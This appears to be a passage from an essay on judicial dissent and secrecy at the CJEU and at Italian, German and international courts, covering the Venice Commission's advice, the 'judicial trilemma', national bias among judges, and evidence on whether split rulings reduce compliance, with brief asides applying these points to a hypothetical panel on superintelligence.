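### Where disagreement surfaces anyway

Before the CJEU decides a case that raises a new point of law, one of its eleven advocates general usually publishes a signed opinion that works through the arguments and recommends a result. Advocates general are members of the Court, but they have no vote and do not take part in the judges' deliberations. Raffaelli reports that some scholars consider this an adequate substitute for dissents, because readers get a second view of the case while the judges keep their independence and collegiality.

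The advocate general's opinion works best as a substitute for dissent when the judges reject her recommendation. Readers can then compare two sets of reasons, although they cannot tell whether any judge agreed with her. When the judges follow her, the public gets two versions of the winning side's argument and nothing from any judges who disagreed. She also writes before the ruling, so she cannot point out its mistakes.

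France's administrative courts, which hear most disputes with the state, have a similar officer called the rapporteur public. This member of the court gives an independent opinion at a public hearing on what questions the case raises and how the court should answer them, but does not vote. Until 2009 the title was "government commissioner", which was misleading because the officer did not speak for the government.

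Outsiders look for signs of dissent at Italy's Constitutional Court in the names on its rulings. Each ruling names the judge who presented the case to the others and the judge who wrote the text, usually the same person. When the names differ, the first judge has probably declined to write a ruling she opposed, though Mazzarolli points out that she might have been ill. A paper on the Court's website quotes a description of this device as an intermediate solution between true dissent and absolute secrecy, but objects that it leaves out the dissenter's reasons, which are the part worth having. Ruggeri, a constitutional scholar, sees these replacements becoming more common and takes them as a sign of growing unease among the judges.

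Nicolò Zanon, who sat on the Court from 2014 to 2023, gave up the drafting of ruling 278 of 2020, on limitation periods for crimes during the Covid emergency. He had presented the case, but his colleague Giovanni Amoroso wrote the text. When Zanon retired, his fellow judge Viganò (2023) said in a farewell speech that in at least two of the cases where Zanon gave up the drafting, Zanon had thought the ruling did too little to protect the individual. The speech is on the Court's website, so a sitting judge has publicly outlined a colleague's objections.

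After his term, Zanon published the objections in full in *Le opinioni dissenzienti in Corte costituzionale* (2024), which covers ten disagreements, nine with rulings and one with the Court's program of prison visits. He accepts that the majority's decision keeps its full legal force. In his view, a dissent shows that the judges could have decided differently and keeps an alternative available for the future. Vignudelli (2024) credits the book with reviving the Italian debate.

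The book also led to a dispute over whether a court's opponents will exploit what a dissenting judge publishes. In April 2024 the journalist Donatella Stasio wrote in the newspaper *La Stampa* that the political right was using the book to delegitimize the Court, shortly before parliament was due to elect four new judges. She compared the method with those used in Hungary and Poland. In *Dissentire dalla Corte non danneggia le istituzioni*, Zanon (2024) replied that he saw no sign of any plan to change the Court's membership. He added that, on Stasio's reasoning, a jurist would have to give up his scholarly convictions for fear of how others might use them. He is right about the principle, but politicians may still have exploited the book, and a newspaper exchange is weak evidence either way. If he had been free to publish his dissents with the rulings, the majority could at least have answered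 him in the same document.

Mazzarolli finds the Court's current practice inconsistent. Since 2020 it has accepted submissions from amici curiae, outside groups with an interest in the question, and it may hear well-known experts. Its rulings record these outsiders' views but omit disagreements among the judges, who are themselves experts in constitutional law.

### How Germany came to allow dissents

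German courts made exceptions to secrecy long before the reform. Prussia kept its judges' votes secret from the public, but an outvoted judge could put a written dissent in the closed part of the file, which protected him if someone later brought an action against the whole court. After the Second World War, Bavaria's constitutional court began to publish dissents without the judges' names. At the federal level, Social Democrats introduced a bill in December 1949 to allow published dissents. Opponents defeated it with the same arguments used in 1875, and a compromise that would have kept dissents anonymous also failed. The 1951 act on the new Federal Constitutional Court did not mention dissents.

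The Court soon found that secrecy could harm its authority. In 1952, while it was considering the treaties for a European Defense Community, rumors spread that its judges were closely divided. According to Kelemen, the Court published the vote, which was twenty to two, to stop the rumors.

In 1957 judges on the constitutional court of the state of Bremen published signed dissents. Camoni reports that the court's rules let a judge record a dissent but did not provide for publishing it. The federal court had banned the Communist Party the year before, and the Bremen court had to decide whether elected Communists kept their seats. It held that members of the state parliament lost theirs and city councilors did not. One group of three judges thought the ban could not automatically cost anyone a seat, and another group of three thought it made no sense to treat the two assemblies differently.

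The change at the Constitutional Court began with the *Spiegel* case of 1966. The news magazine had complained about the seizure of its copies and presses in an investigation over state secrets. The judges divided evenly, which under the Court's rules left the seizure standing. The Court published both sides' arguments without naming the judges, although no law provided for this. In June 1967 the full Court voted nine to six in favor of introducing dissents, even though its president, Gebhard Müller, opposed them. A national congress of jurists backed the idea by a very large majority in 1968, and parliament passed a law allowing dissents in December 1970. Three judges signed the first dissents, in a case about telephone tapping, six days before the law was promulgated.

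The law covers only the Constitutional Court, and Germany's ordinary courts still keep their votes secret. A judge who disagreed during the deliberations may attach a signed opinion to the ruling, and the Court may publish the vote count. The Court's rules are meant to keep some of the advantages of closed deliberation. A judge who intends to dissent must tell the others as soon as possible and deliver the text within three weeks of the decision. Any member may ask to reopen the discussion in response to the dissent. Grimm recalls that the majority rarely did so, which suggests that this last rule matters less than its drafters hoped.

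Neither side's predictions came true. By Camoni's figures, 168 of 2,295 decisions (7.3%) carried a dissent between 1971 and 2019. The share was 8.5% in the 1970s and about 5.5% in the 1980s, but it passed 15% between 2004 and 2008, so it has been less steady than Camoni suggests. He finds that judges have mostly kept dissents for the most sensitive questions, such as abortion and artistic freedom, and have not used them for party politics. The former judge Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, who wrote about one dissent a year, agreed in a 2021 interview with Valentiner that her dissents were especially numerous. In the United States, Bumatay wrote more than fifty in a few years.

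The election rules and term limits for the German court's judges may explain this restraint better than the rules on dissent do. Judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected, which tends to keep out strong partisans. The 1970 amendment also gave them a single twelve-year term, so they can dissent without risking reappointment. German experience is therefore weaker evidence for a court like the CJEU, whose judges depend on governments for a second term. Willi Geiger, a judge from 1951 to 1977, later published a volume of the dissents he had kept secret before the reform, much as Zanon has done in Italy.

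### The Venice Commission's advice

By 2018 most of Europe had followed Germany in allowing separate opinions, and the Venice Commission found a growing trend among constitutional courts to do so. Of the Council of Europe's 47 member states at the time, 36 expressly provided for separate opinions, and the other 11 either did not allow them or had no rule. Some countries have compromised. When Kelemen wrote, for example, Latvia's constitutional court kept dissents in the case file for three months before publishing them.

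In 2012, Raffaelli counted seven of the EU's 27 states that never allowed dissents: Austria, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. The Venice Commission left out the Netherlands, which has no constitutional court, and added Ireland because of its constitutional cases. By March 2020, Saint-Hilaire and Sirota (2020), in *Dissenting from the Venice Commission on Dissenting Opinions*, listed only the six states on both lists. None of the six appears to have changed its rule by late 2026, though the most recent confirmation is for Italy, where Mazzarolli thought in October 2025 that dissents would probably never be allowed. Camoni observes that no other country has debated dissents for so long with so little result as Italy. Italian members of parliament introduced reform bills in 2020 and 2021. Austria's government, a coalition of conservatives and Greens, also proposed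 allowing dissents, but the opposition parties and apparently the judges resisted.

The Commission favors separate opinions but leaves the choice to each state. One of its three rapporteurs, Christoph Grabenwarter, belonged to the Austrian court, which forbids them, and the others were Šimáčková and a German constitutional judge, Monika Hermanns. Šimáčková summarizes their advice to states that allow separate opinions:

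- Writing one should be a right and not a duty.
- It should explain how the court could have decided differently, without calling the majority's solution poor.
- It should be a last resort, after the judge has tried to influence the majority.
- The majority should have the chance to respond and to amend its text.
- The judges' code of conduct should say which lines a dissenter may not cross.
- The court should always publish it with the ruling.

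A dispute in Romania prompted the last item. The president of the constitutional court refused to publish a judge's dissents, which accused the majority of interfering with the rule of law. In 2017 the court decided that a separate opinion may not become a direct criticism of the ruling. The president can now ask a judge to rewrite an opinion and can withhold it if the judge refuses. Šimáčková also regrets an omission from the report. In 2021 a Czech judge used his dissent from a ruling on Covid shop closures to describe in detail what his colleagues had said before the vote. She thinks this breached the secrecy of deliberation, and that dissenters should publish their own reasons without reporting the debate.

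Saint-Hilaire and Sirota, who teach law in Canada and New Zealand, welcome the Commission's support for dissent but reject most of the conditions it attaches. They doubt that a dissent can propose a better solution without exposing weaknesses in the majority's, especially if the dissent is convincing. If treating dissent as a "last resort" means more than talking to colleagues first, they think it will push judges to hide real disagreements in muddled rulings that give later courts little guidance. They also see no evidence that common-law judges are beholden to the politicians who appointed them. If some are, Saint-Hilaire and Sirota would rather change how governments appoint judges than silence them, though that reform is harder where 27 governments would have to agree.

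Their most practical objection is that people could use the code of conduct to harass a dissenter with complaints about the dissent's tone, even if the complaints nearly always failed. Romania's example supports them, because its rule against direct criticism of the ruling is close to the Commission's own advice on tone. The Commission's version is much safer because the court would publish an offending dissent anyway, but the author could still face proceedings for writing it.

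## Separate opinions at international courts, and who appoints the judges

At an international court, the governments that choose the judges are often parties to its cases. A judge at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) may have to rule on a border claim by the country that put her forward, and she may want its support when her term ends. If the court publishes her vote, that government will know how she voted. Almost every international court lets judges publish dissents despite this risk. Sarmiento Lamus (2020), in *The proliferation of dissenting opinions in international law*, names only two exceptions, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) and the Andean Tribunal of Justice, whose founders copied the CJEU's design.

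### The rules at four courts

The four courts below cover most of the range of practice on separate opinions and judicial appointments. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints, mostly from individuals, against states that belong to the European Convention on Human Rights. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes until 2019.

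| Court | Who chooses the judges | Term | Separate opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ | UN General Assembly and Security Council | Nine years, renewable | Signed |
| European Court of Human Rights | Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, from three candidates named by each state | Nine years, not renewable | Signed |
| WTO Appellate Body | All WTO members, by consensus | Four years, renewable once | Anonymous |
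| CJEU | EU governments, by common accord | Six years, renewable | None |

Article 57 of the ICJ's Statute entitles any judge to deliver a separate opinion when the judgment does not represent the judges' unanimous opinion "in whole or in part". The rule goes back to 1920, when a League of Nations committee of common-law and civil-law jurists drafted the statute of the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice. The committee proposed that outvoted judges could record that they dissented but not why. The League's Council changed the draft to let them publish their reasons.

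The right to publish a dissent suited the Permanent Court of International Justice, whose statute called for judges from the world's principal legal systems, who would sometimes disagree because of their training. It also helped with recruitment. Sarmiento Lamus repeats an account by the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht that Max Huber, a Swiss judge on the court, would hardly have accepted the post without the "Anglo-Saxon system" of dissent. In 1945 the drafters of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) extended the right from "dissenting judges" to "any judge", which also covered concurring opinions.

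The drafters of the European Convention copied the sentence almost word for word in 1950. They were modeling a new court on the ICJ, and many of their governments had accepted the formula five years earlier. They seem to have had no elaborate theory of dissent.

The WTO's 1994 rules on dispute settlement allow members of the Appellate Body to express individual opinions, but only anonymously. Three of the seven members heard each appeal, and the body's own procedures required them to make every effort to reach a consensus. They had only ninety days to decide and have the report translated, which left little time for writing dissents, and they rarely wrote any.

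Sarmiento Lamus counts 145 ICJ judgments and advisory opinions between 1948 and February 2019, of which 134 carried at least one dissent. That figure is a little high for present purposes, because he does not limit the term "dissenting opinion" to judges who voted against the result. At the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 71 of 403 judgments carried a dissent, and at the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, 7 of 51 did. At the European Court of Human Rights, about 30% of some 2,000 judgments up to April 2001 were not unanimous.

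The size of the bench explains part of the gap. If each judge independently dissented in 15% of cases, at least one judge would dissent in 91% of cases on a bench of fifteen, like the ICJ's, and in 68% on a bench of seven, which is usual in human rights cases. Judges do not decide independently, so these figures only illustrate the effect. The ICJ also decides a few large disputes a year, while the human rights courts hear many cases that resemble earlier ones.

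The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offenses, permits dissent but discourages it. Its trial judges must try to reach unanimity. If they fail, they issue one decision containing the majority and minority views, and two of the three judges are enough to convict. Maučec and Dothan (2022), in *Judicial Dissent at the International Criminal Court*, report critics' objections that many of the countries under the Court's jurisdiction do not allow dissents in criminal cases, and that a published dissent could expose the judges to political pressure and weaken the Court's authority.

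### The Judicial Trilemma

Whether a published vote exposes a judge to pressure depends on what her government can do to her afterwards. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack develop this point in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017), arguing that states can fully have only two of the three things they want from an international court: independence, accountability and transparency. Independence is the judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law without outside influence. Accountability is a check on individual judges, which they measure mainly by whether a judge needs reappointment. Transparency means only that outsiders can find out how each judge voted, usually from signed opinions.

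A government can punish a judge for her vote only if it knows how she voted and controls something she wants. Both conditions hold when judges sign their opinions and can be reappointed, so a judge who hopes for a second term has a reason to vote as the government wishes. Secret votes protect her independence because the government cannot tell whether she opposed it. A single term also protects it, even if her dissents are public, because the government has no second term to withhold.

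The CJEU has independence and accountability, with renewable terms and secret votes. Since 2010 Strasbourg has had independence and transparency, with single terms and signed opinions. The ICJ has accountability and transparency, so Dunoff and Pollack expect its judges to be less independent. They think Strasbourg and the ICC, which also has single nine-year terms, have the best design, but they do not claim that one design is right for every court.

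The WTO Appellate Body tried to keep its members' votes secret, as the CJEU does, but only three members heard each case. Anonymity gives little protection on so small a bench, since governments can guess who wrote a dissent. It gives none when the three are unanimous, because everyone then knows how each of them voted. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member, publicly citing four reports from cases he had heard.

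Jennifer Hillman, an American, sat on the Appellate Body until 2011. Her paper *Independence at the Top of the Triangle* (2017) quotes trade-press reports that the US Trade Representative's office thought she had not dissented aggressively enough in cases about measures against imports, and wanted a successor "more willing to boldly defend U.S. interests in Geneva." She had sat on only one appeal that directly challenged such an American measure, on tires from China, and the Appellate Body had upheld the measure. American officials apparently wanted dissents as proof of loyalty, even though dissents were supposed to be anonymous.

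It is hard to know how much the prospect of reappointment influences judges, because few would admit to an interviewer that they adjust their rulings to keep their jobs. Most of the judges Dunoff and Pollack interviewed would not concede that reappointment was on their minds, though a former ICJ president, speaking anonymously, was more open about the pressure. When sixteen judges from eleven international courts met in 2007, they agreed that most of their colleagues do not change their conduct to stay on the bench. But they thought the threat to judicial independence, or at least to its appearance, was "too great to be ignored".

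### Objections to the trilemma

The journal that published the theory also ran a symposium on it. Most contributors accepted that appointment and publication have to be considered together, and argued about what the three terms leave out.

Hillman asks to whom a judge is accountable. Any WTO member could block a reappointment, and a member seeking a second term did not need a fresh nomination from home. A judge who must satisfy many governments about equally depends less on any one of them. Likewise, candidates for the CJEU must now pass an expert panel that assesses their suitability, and the panel has given negative opinions on some sitting judges. If judges worry more about that panel than about their own governments, renewable terms are less dangerous than the trilemma implies. Hillman also doubts that a judge with a nine-year term at the ICJ wants another term as badly as someone with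 a four-year term at the WTO.

She also disagrees with Dunoff and Pollack about anonymous dissents. She considers a court that regularly publishes them transparent, because readers can assess the arguments without knowing who drafted them. This is true for readers who want to know what is wrong with the ruling. But readers of an unsigned dissent cannot tell whether its author always sides with the same government, and they would want to know that before deciding how much time to give a difficult technical argument.

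In *Independence and Impartiality in the Judicial Trilemma*, Helen Keller, then a Strasbourg judge, and Severin Meier object that the theory mixes up independence and impartiality. They argue that independence is necessary for impartiality but not sufficient. A judge whom nobody can punish is still influenced by her upbringing and convictions when she reads the law, and she will have most trouble with the biases she has never noticed. Rules about terms of office or signed opinions cannot remove those biases, but a colleague may point out in a dissent an assumption that the majority took for granted.

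Keller and Meier also think that Strasbourg's judges need more protection than a single term provides. The judges' immunity covers only their work, so their state can prosecute them for something unrelated when they travel home. After they leave office, they remain immune only for what they said and did as judges, and some former judges have come under pressure over their work on the Court. In 2013 the Parliamentary Assembly proposed lifelong diplomatic immunity for the judges and their families. Keller and Meier support this in principle, with an exception for prosecutions that are clearly not political. The argument applies more strongly to experts who serve on one panel for a few months, because most of their careers would still depend on employers and governments at home.

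Another contributor, the international lawyer Gleider Hernández, criticized the theory's American assumptions. According to the *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack*, he would add the court's collective authority as a fourth corner of the triangle. This addition helps explain the WTO, where members of the new Appellate Body sought consensus partly to establish its standing, not just to hide their individual positions from their governments.

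The most worrying objection is that governments can get around the protections. If a government cannot remove one judge, it may attack the whole court. Ecuador gave its Supreme Court justices life tenure, yet politicians appointed or dissolved three Supreme Courts between 1998 and 2005. Secrecy can fail in a similar way. From 1992 to 1997, Peru tried terrorism cases before "faceless" judges whose identities were secret. Armed groups responded by attacking judges and prosecutors in general, and people inside the system soon leaked the names to protect themselves. If a government threatened to block everyone on an anonymous panel, the members who had voted in its favor would have the same reason to reveal who had voted against it.

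The United States punished the Appellate Body as a whole. In 2017, Hillman still hoped that other countries' support for the body's independence would prevail. But the United States went on to block every new appointment, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear an appeal. Secret votes would not have prevented this, because the American complaint was by then about the institution.

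### How judges and arbitrators vote on their own side's cases

Hillman also points out that the theory assumes judges might favor their home states in their decisions, which she calls unproven. Several researchers have tested this assumption, and their results differ by court.

In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?* (2005), Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo tested whether judges' ties to a party predicted their votes in disputes between states. Each vote must favor one party or the other, so without bias the average party would win about half of the votes. Judges voted for their own state about 90% of the time. The study also found that judges favored states about as wealthy as their own, and it found weaker evidence that they favored states with similar political systems.

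A gap of that size is hard to dismiss, but it could have several causes. A judge from the same legal system as one of the parties may find its arguments more natural, even if nobody has pressured her. The figure also includes judges ad hoc. A state with no judge of its nationality on the bench may choose one for the case, and will naturally look for a lawyer who is likely to agree with it. This arrangement also limits the harm, because the votes of the two sides' judges tend to cancel each other out, and each judge has only one vote among fifteen or more.

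The evidence from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is more encouraging. In *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), the political scientist Erik Voeten used the Court's published dissents to estimate how readily each judge deferred to governments, then looked for departures from that pattern when particular states were defendants. He found no evidence that judges systematically favored their countries' allies or culturally similar states, but some evidence that judges with less secure careers were more likely to support their own government. Judges' views on how far human rights law should restrain governments in general mattered most. Judges from former socialist countries were more likely to find violations by their own governments.

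National bias is easier to see at the Court than at the ICJ, because the judge elected for the accused state always sits when a chamber of seven hears the case. That judge's vote can change the result only if the other six split three to three. Voeten's data come from before 2010, when judges could still seek a second term, so they are better evidence for the reform that ended second terms than for how the present Court behaves.

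Both studies relied on published votes. The CJEU does not publish its judges' votes, so researchers cannot test it in the same way. Defenders of secrecy can answer that judges have less reason to favor their governments if those governments cannot see how they voted. That is plausible but much harder to check.

Investor–state arbitration has the most direct form of appointment. When a foreign company claims that a government has broken an investment treaty, each side usually picks one arbitrator, and a third presides. In *Dissenting Opinions by Party-Appointed Arbitrators in Investment Arbitration* (2010), the Dutch arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 published decisions and found dissents in 34. Nearly all came from the arbitrator appointed by a party that had lost all or part of the case. He concluded that party-appointed arbitrators should dissent only in exceptional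 circumstances.

A dissent always argues against the majority's result, so it can be expected to favor the losing party. But if appointment made no difference, the loser's appointee would write only about a third of dissents, and the presiding arbitrator and the winner's appointee would write the rest. This comparison is weaker where both sides lost part of the case, because a dissent by either side's appointee would then fit van den Berg's description. Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg defended party-appointed arbitrators in 2013, arguing that parties legitimately choose people whose known legal views suit their case, so an arbitrator may sincerely agree with the party that chose her. Nobody dissented in more than 110 of the same 150 decisions, so appointees often signed awards against the party that chose them.

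Even if Brower and Rosenberg are right about motive, van den Berg's count makes these dissents less useful as evidence. If readers can predict who will dissent once they know which party lost, they learn little from the fact that someone dissented and have to judge the reasoning for themselves. The losing party can still use the dissent, and Sarmiento Lamus notes that some requests to annul awards rely on the dissenting arbitrator's views. If Washington and Beijing each named half of a panel on superintelligence, a split along national lines would raise the same suspicion, but a Chinese member's dissent from a finding that Beijing wanted would be hard to ignore.

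Dissents can also be insincere. Three Venezuelan judges who had lost their posts told the Inter-American Court in 2004 that colleagues had begun to dissent systematically from important rulings against President Hugo Chávez's government and had won confirmation or promotion. Maučec and Dothan report that some scholars suspect judges of dissenting to please an outside audience when they secretly agree with the majority and are sure the result won't change.

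Interviews with judges suggest that a judge's profession matters as well as who appointed her. Maučec interviewed 14 current and former ICC judges, who described colleagues who had been criminal judges at home as more likely to publish a dissent. They said diplomats and professors of international law preferred to negotiate until the Court could issue a single view. The judges' impressions of one another may be inaccurate, as the researchers acknowledge. Still, governments that filled a panel with diplomats would probably see fewer dissents than governments that appointed practicing specialists, even if the members disagreed just as much.

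### How courts protect judges from the states that name them

The simplest remedy is a long, non-renewable term. Strasbourg's judges first had nine-year terms and could seek re-election. When the Court became full-time in 1998, states shortened the term to six years and kept it renewable, so judges seeking re-election needed their governments to renominate them sooner. Judges had long pressed for single terms. States agreed to a single nine-year term in Protocol 14, an amendment to the Convention opened for signature in 2004. It took effect in June 2010, after Russia became the last country to ratify it.

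Nine years is long enough to learn the job, which answers one of the better arguments for renewal. Hillman says that Appellate Body members wanted a second four-year term partly because it took so long to master the case law and build good working relations with colleagues. She and a departing colleague, Lilia Bautista, both recommended a longer, single term in their farewell remarks. To make up for the lost accountability, Hillman would have governments check the institution instead of individual judges. For example, WTO members could adopt a binding interpretation of a rule when they think the judges have misread it, which would correct the law without punishing a judge.

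A single term does not remove the worry about a judge's next job, though electing older judges reduces it, and pensions would help too.

Anonymity works best on a large bench whose judges usually keep their deliberations confidential. It should suit the CJEU's Grand Chamber of fifteen judges better than a three-member bench in Geneva. It does not protect a judge if a colleague reveals their identity.

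Another remedy is to stop the parties from choosing their judges. Jan Paulsson, an arbitrator who shares van den Berg's doubts, has argued that a neutral institution should appoint all three members of an arbitral tribunal. The European Union and Canada adopted a version of this idea in their 2016 trade agreement, which provides for a standing investment tribunal of fifteen members, five from the EU, five from Canada and five from other countries. Cases are assigned by rotation so that a party cannot pick its judge. The tribunal did not start work when most of the agreement took effect in 2017.

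The ICJ, by contrast, has kept its judges ad hoc. States accept its jurisdiction voluntarily in most cases, and some might not accept it if nobody on the bench knew their legal system. Defenders usually argue that a judge ad hoc makes sure her colleagues have understood the state's argument, but she could do that without a vote, much as the Advocate General does at the CJEU.

### South West Africa, 1966

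One of the ICJ's most contested judgments, in the South West Africa cases, shows what signed opinions reveal when a bench is evenly divided. After the First World War, the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, and South Africa later extended apartheid there. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa in 1960. In 1962 the Court held by eight votes to seven that it could hear the case.

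By 1966 one judge had died, another was ill, and Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan did not sit. The remaining fourteen, including one ad hoc judge for each side, split seven to seven, so the president, Percy Spender of Australia, cast the deciding vote. The Court held that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in how South Africa treated the territory's people, and dismissed the case without ruling on apartheid.

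All seven outvoted judges published dissents. Philip Jessup, an American, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law" and set out his reasons at length. Kotaro Tanaka of Japan addressed the question the majority had avoided, arguing that international law required South Africa to treat people of different races equally. Spender objected, in a declaration attached to the judgment, that separate opinions should not go beyond the matters the Court had decided.

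The Inter-American Court now has a rule of this kind. Sarmiento Lamus reports that a dissent there must keep to the issues the judgment addresses. This rule prevents judges from using a case to publish essays on unrelated questions. But under Spender's version, a majority that declined to examine a problem could stop the minority from examining it, and Tanaka's opinion would have lost its most important part.

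The signed opinions also let readers check for national loyalty. Each ad hoc judge voted for the side that had chosen him. The other twelve did not split along Cold War lines, since the Polish judge voted with the majority while the Soviet and American judges both dissented.

The judgment would have infuriated African and Asian governments even without the dissents, but the dissents let them quote seven of the Court's own judges. Later that year the UN elected judges from Nigeria and the Philippines to the Court, which is roughly what Dunoff and Pollack mean by accountability. States brought the Court only one new dispute between 1963 and 1970, though this lull began before the judgment, so the judgment cannot fully explain it.

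In 1978 the Court changed its rules so that each judgment names the judges who voted on either side. Readers in 1966 had identified the majority by elimination, because seven judges signed dissents and only seven others could have formed it.

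## What a published dissent does to the ruling it accompanies

The seven dissents in the South West Africa cases gave the judgment's critics something to quote, and judges have long worried about this effect. Justice Edward White wrote in an 1895 dissent that an elaborate dissent could only "weaken the effect of the opinion of the majority". Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Bush v. Gore*, the case that settled the 2000 presidential election, warned that the appearance of a split decision could undermine confidence in the Court. *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (Salamone, 2014) quotes both justices, along with Learned Hand, who thought that people who see judges disagree feel free to ignore a ruling if they are fairly sure of not being caught.

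Defenders of dissent reply that a majority reasons better when it expects a public critic. Both claims could be true, since a dissent might make a ruling better argued and also easier to disobey. Researchers have tested both effects, but they have done much more work on whether dissent makes rulings easier to disobey.

### Does the majority write a better opinion?

Apart from judges' own accounts, the evidence that dissent improves a majority's reasons is indirect. Haire, Moyer and Treier (2013), in *Diversity, Deliberation, and Judicial Opinion Writing*, tested whether panels with more women and minority judges write fuller opinions, using 2,050 published opinions from the US federal courts of appeals between 1997 and 2002. They measured how much law each majority opinion covered by counting its headnotes, the short summaries that lawyers at the publisher West write for each point of law.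 An argument gets a headnote if the court develops its reasoning on it. In one case they reprint, the court dismissed the defendant's equal protection claim in a few lines, and West's editors gave it no headnote.

The median majority opinion had eight headnotes when the panel was unanimous and ten when a judge dissented. Bigger cases could explain part of that gap, so Haire and colleagues adjusted for the number of lawyers, the court and its workload, the type of claim, and whether the panel upheld only part of the decision below. After these adjustments, a dissent was still associated with about 28% more headnotes (a coefficient of 0.249 on a logarithmic scale). Concurring opinions made no detectable difference, and neither did having judges appointed by presidents of different parties in the majority.

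Haire and colleagues infer that strong disagreement changes what a majority writes and that mild disagreement does not. They may be right, but dissent was only a control variable in their study, and judges dissent more in cases where there is more to argue about, which their adjustments cannot fully correct for. When a panel upheld one part of a decision and reversed another, its opinion had about 58% more headnotes, presumably because it had more to decide, so the count partly measures the complexity of the case. A higher count also does not mean better reasoning. Haire and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they point out that an opinion covering fewer issues may be clearer to the lower courts that have to apply it. US majority opinions also tend to be longer when a judge dissents, but the same doubts apply to length.

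Drafts would be better evidence, and some survive. Haire and colleagues mention that Owens and Black used the papers of a retired federal appeals judge to follow how judges revised their drafts after colleagues made suggestions or threats. Lawyers could grade the majority's drafts from before and after a dissent circulated, without knowing which came first. Researchers would also need to grade drafts from unanimous cases for comparison, since most second drafts improve on the first anyway.

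Wider coverage by itself would help a panel ruling on superintelligence. A court that overlooks an argument can usually deal with it when another litigant raises it, but a certifying panel that overlooked a way a system could escape control might not get another case. Even if a dissent only made the majority write a paragraph about that possibility, readers would know that the majority had considered it and why it was not worried.

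### Do governments obey a split ruling?

International human rights courts cannot force governments to obey their rulings. In a 2020 study, Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen start from the idea that governments comply largely because people at home press them to. Opposition politicians, campaign groups and sometimes ministers who already wanted the change use the ruling to argue that the law requires it. A dissent lets their opponents reply that even the judges disagreed about what the law requires.

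Politicians use dissents in this way. In *Hirst v. United Kingdom* (2005), the Strasbourg court ruled twelve to five that Britain's blanket ban on prisoner voting was unlawful. When the House of Lords debated the ruling, Lord Scott said that he and many others found the five dissenters' opinions far more convincing than the majority's. Norwegian politicians who opposed changing the law after another Strasbourg judgment stressed that the court had decided it by the smallest possible majority. In 2015 Italy's Constitutional Court, which does not disclose its own judges' disagreements, listed dissents as one sign that a Strasbourg ruling might not be settled enough to bind Italian judges.

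Naurin and Stiansen first tested whether dissent affects compliance across many cases at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The court orders specific remedies, such as paying compensation, changing a law or prosecuting the people responsible, and then holds hearings on whether the state has complied. Judges can dissent from one remedy and accept the others, so Naurin and Stiansen treated each order separately. Their data covered 1,272 orders from 138 judgments against 21 states. States had fully complied with 55% of the orders, and at least one judge had dissented from 80 orders. They did not count dissents in favor of a stronger remedy, because those give a reluctant government nothing to quote.

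When Naurin and Stiansen adjusted for the type of remedy, dissent was associated with much lower compliance. Without that adjustment, states complied about as often with split orders as with unanimous ones, but most of the split orders concerned money, and states had paid in full 71% of the time. They had complied with only 24% of orders to change legislation and 15% of orders that required prosecutions or other action by their courts.

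They then added other controls. Three measured how hard the state had fought the case: how many preliminary objections it raised, whether it admitted responsibility, and whether it appointed its own ad hoc judge. Others were the number of briefs from outside groups, the kind of right the state had violated, and the strength of its institutions. They also let the baseline rate of compliance vary by country and by judgment. On average, the predicted chance of full compliance was 0.24 for an order with a dissent and 0.56 for a unanimous one.

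That is a large difference, but Naurin and Stiansen warn against treating it as proof that dissent causes disobedience. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would need a correlation of only about 0.15 with both dissent and compliance to make the result statistically insignificant, and they can imagine such a factor. One possibility is the losing state's determination to resist. Most of the dissents came from ad hoc judges whom the losing state had appointed. A determined government is likely to pick a judge who shares its view, and it would probably resist even if that judge kept quiet. Naurin and Stiansen controlled for whether a state appointed a judge, but not for how determined it was. They also mention a case against Costa Rica in which a judge dissented because he believed that life begins at conception, a belief that would probably have led to resistance in Costa Rica after a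 unanimous ruling too. The 80 split orders came from only 11 judgments against 6 states, so a few unusual disputes could account for much of the gap.

The evidence from Strasbourg is broader. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, supervises compliance there and closes a case when it is satisfied. Naurin and Stiansen took 3,735 judgments, each the first to identify a particular problem in a particular country, and measured how long the Committee took to close them. It had closed 2,474 by June 2016, and their model also used the cases that were still open. In 425 judgments, about 11%, at least one judge had dissented in favor of the government. The model gives these average delays, compared with similar judgments without such a dissent:

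| Dissent in favor of the government | Extra time before the case closed |
|---|---|
| At least one judge | about 5 months |
| At least one judge other than the country's own | about 6 months |
| Three of the seven judges | about 8 months |
| Three of the six judges other than the country's own | about 11 months |

These estimates allow for the kind of change the judgment required, its legal importance, how readily the judges tended to rule against governments, and differences between countries. The median case took about 51 months to close, so even the longest delay adds about a fifth to that time. Naurin and Stiansen do not think dissent is a main reason for slow compliance.

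The delay was slightly longer when the analysis left out the judge from the country concerned. This counts against the explanation that the national judge dissents when opinion at home is hostile and that the hostility causes the delay. Controversy could still distort the figures in other ways. Judges may dissent more in cases governments were going to resist anyway, which would make dissent look more harmful than it is. They may also suppress dissents when they expect resistance, as the US justices did in *Brown*, which would hide some of the harm.

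In a later article about the study, Naurin extends the argument to expert agencies, committees and boards. He expects them to have more trouble convincing outsiders if their own members disagree, though he thinks they may also need internal challenge to find the best answer. He and Stiansen tested only courts. Readers may be more used to disagreement among scientists than among judges. If so, a split vote would hurt a scientific panel less than a court. But a panel whose whole task was to establish broad scientific agreement would find a split harder to explain.

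### What the public makes of a split vote

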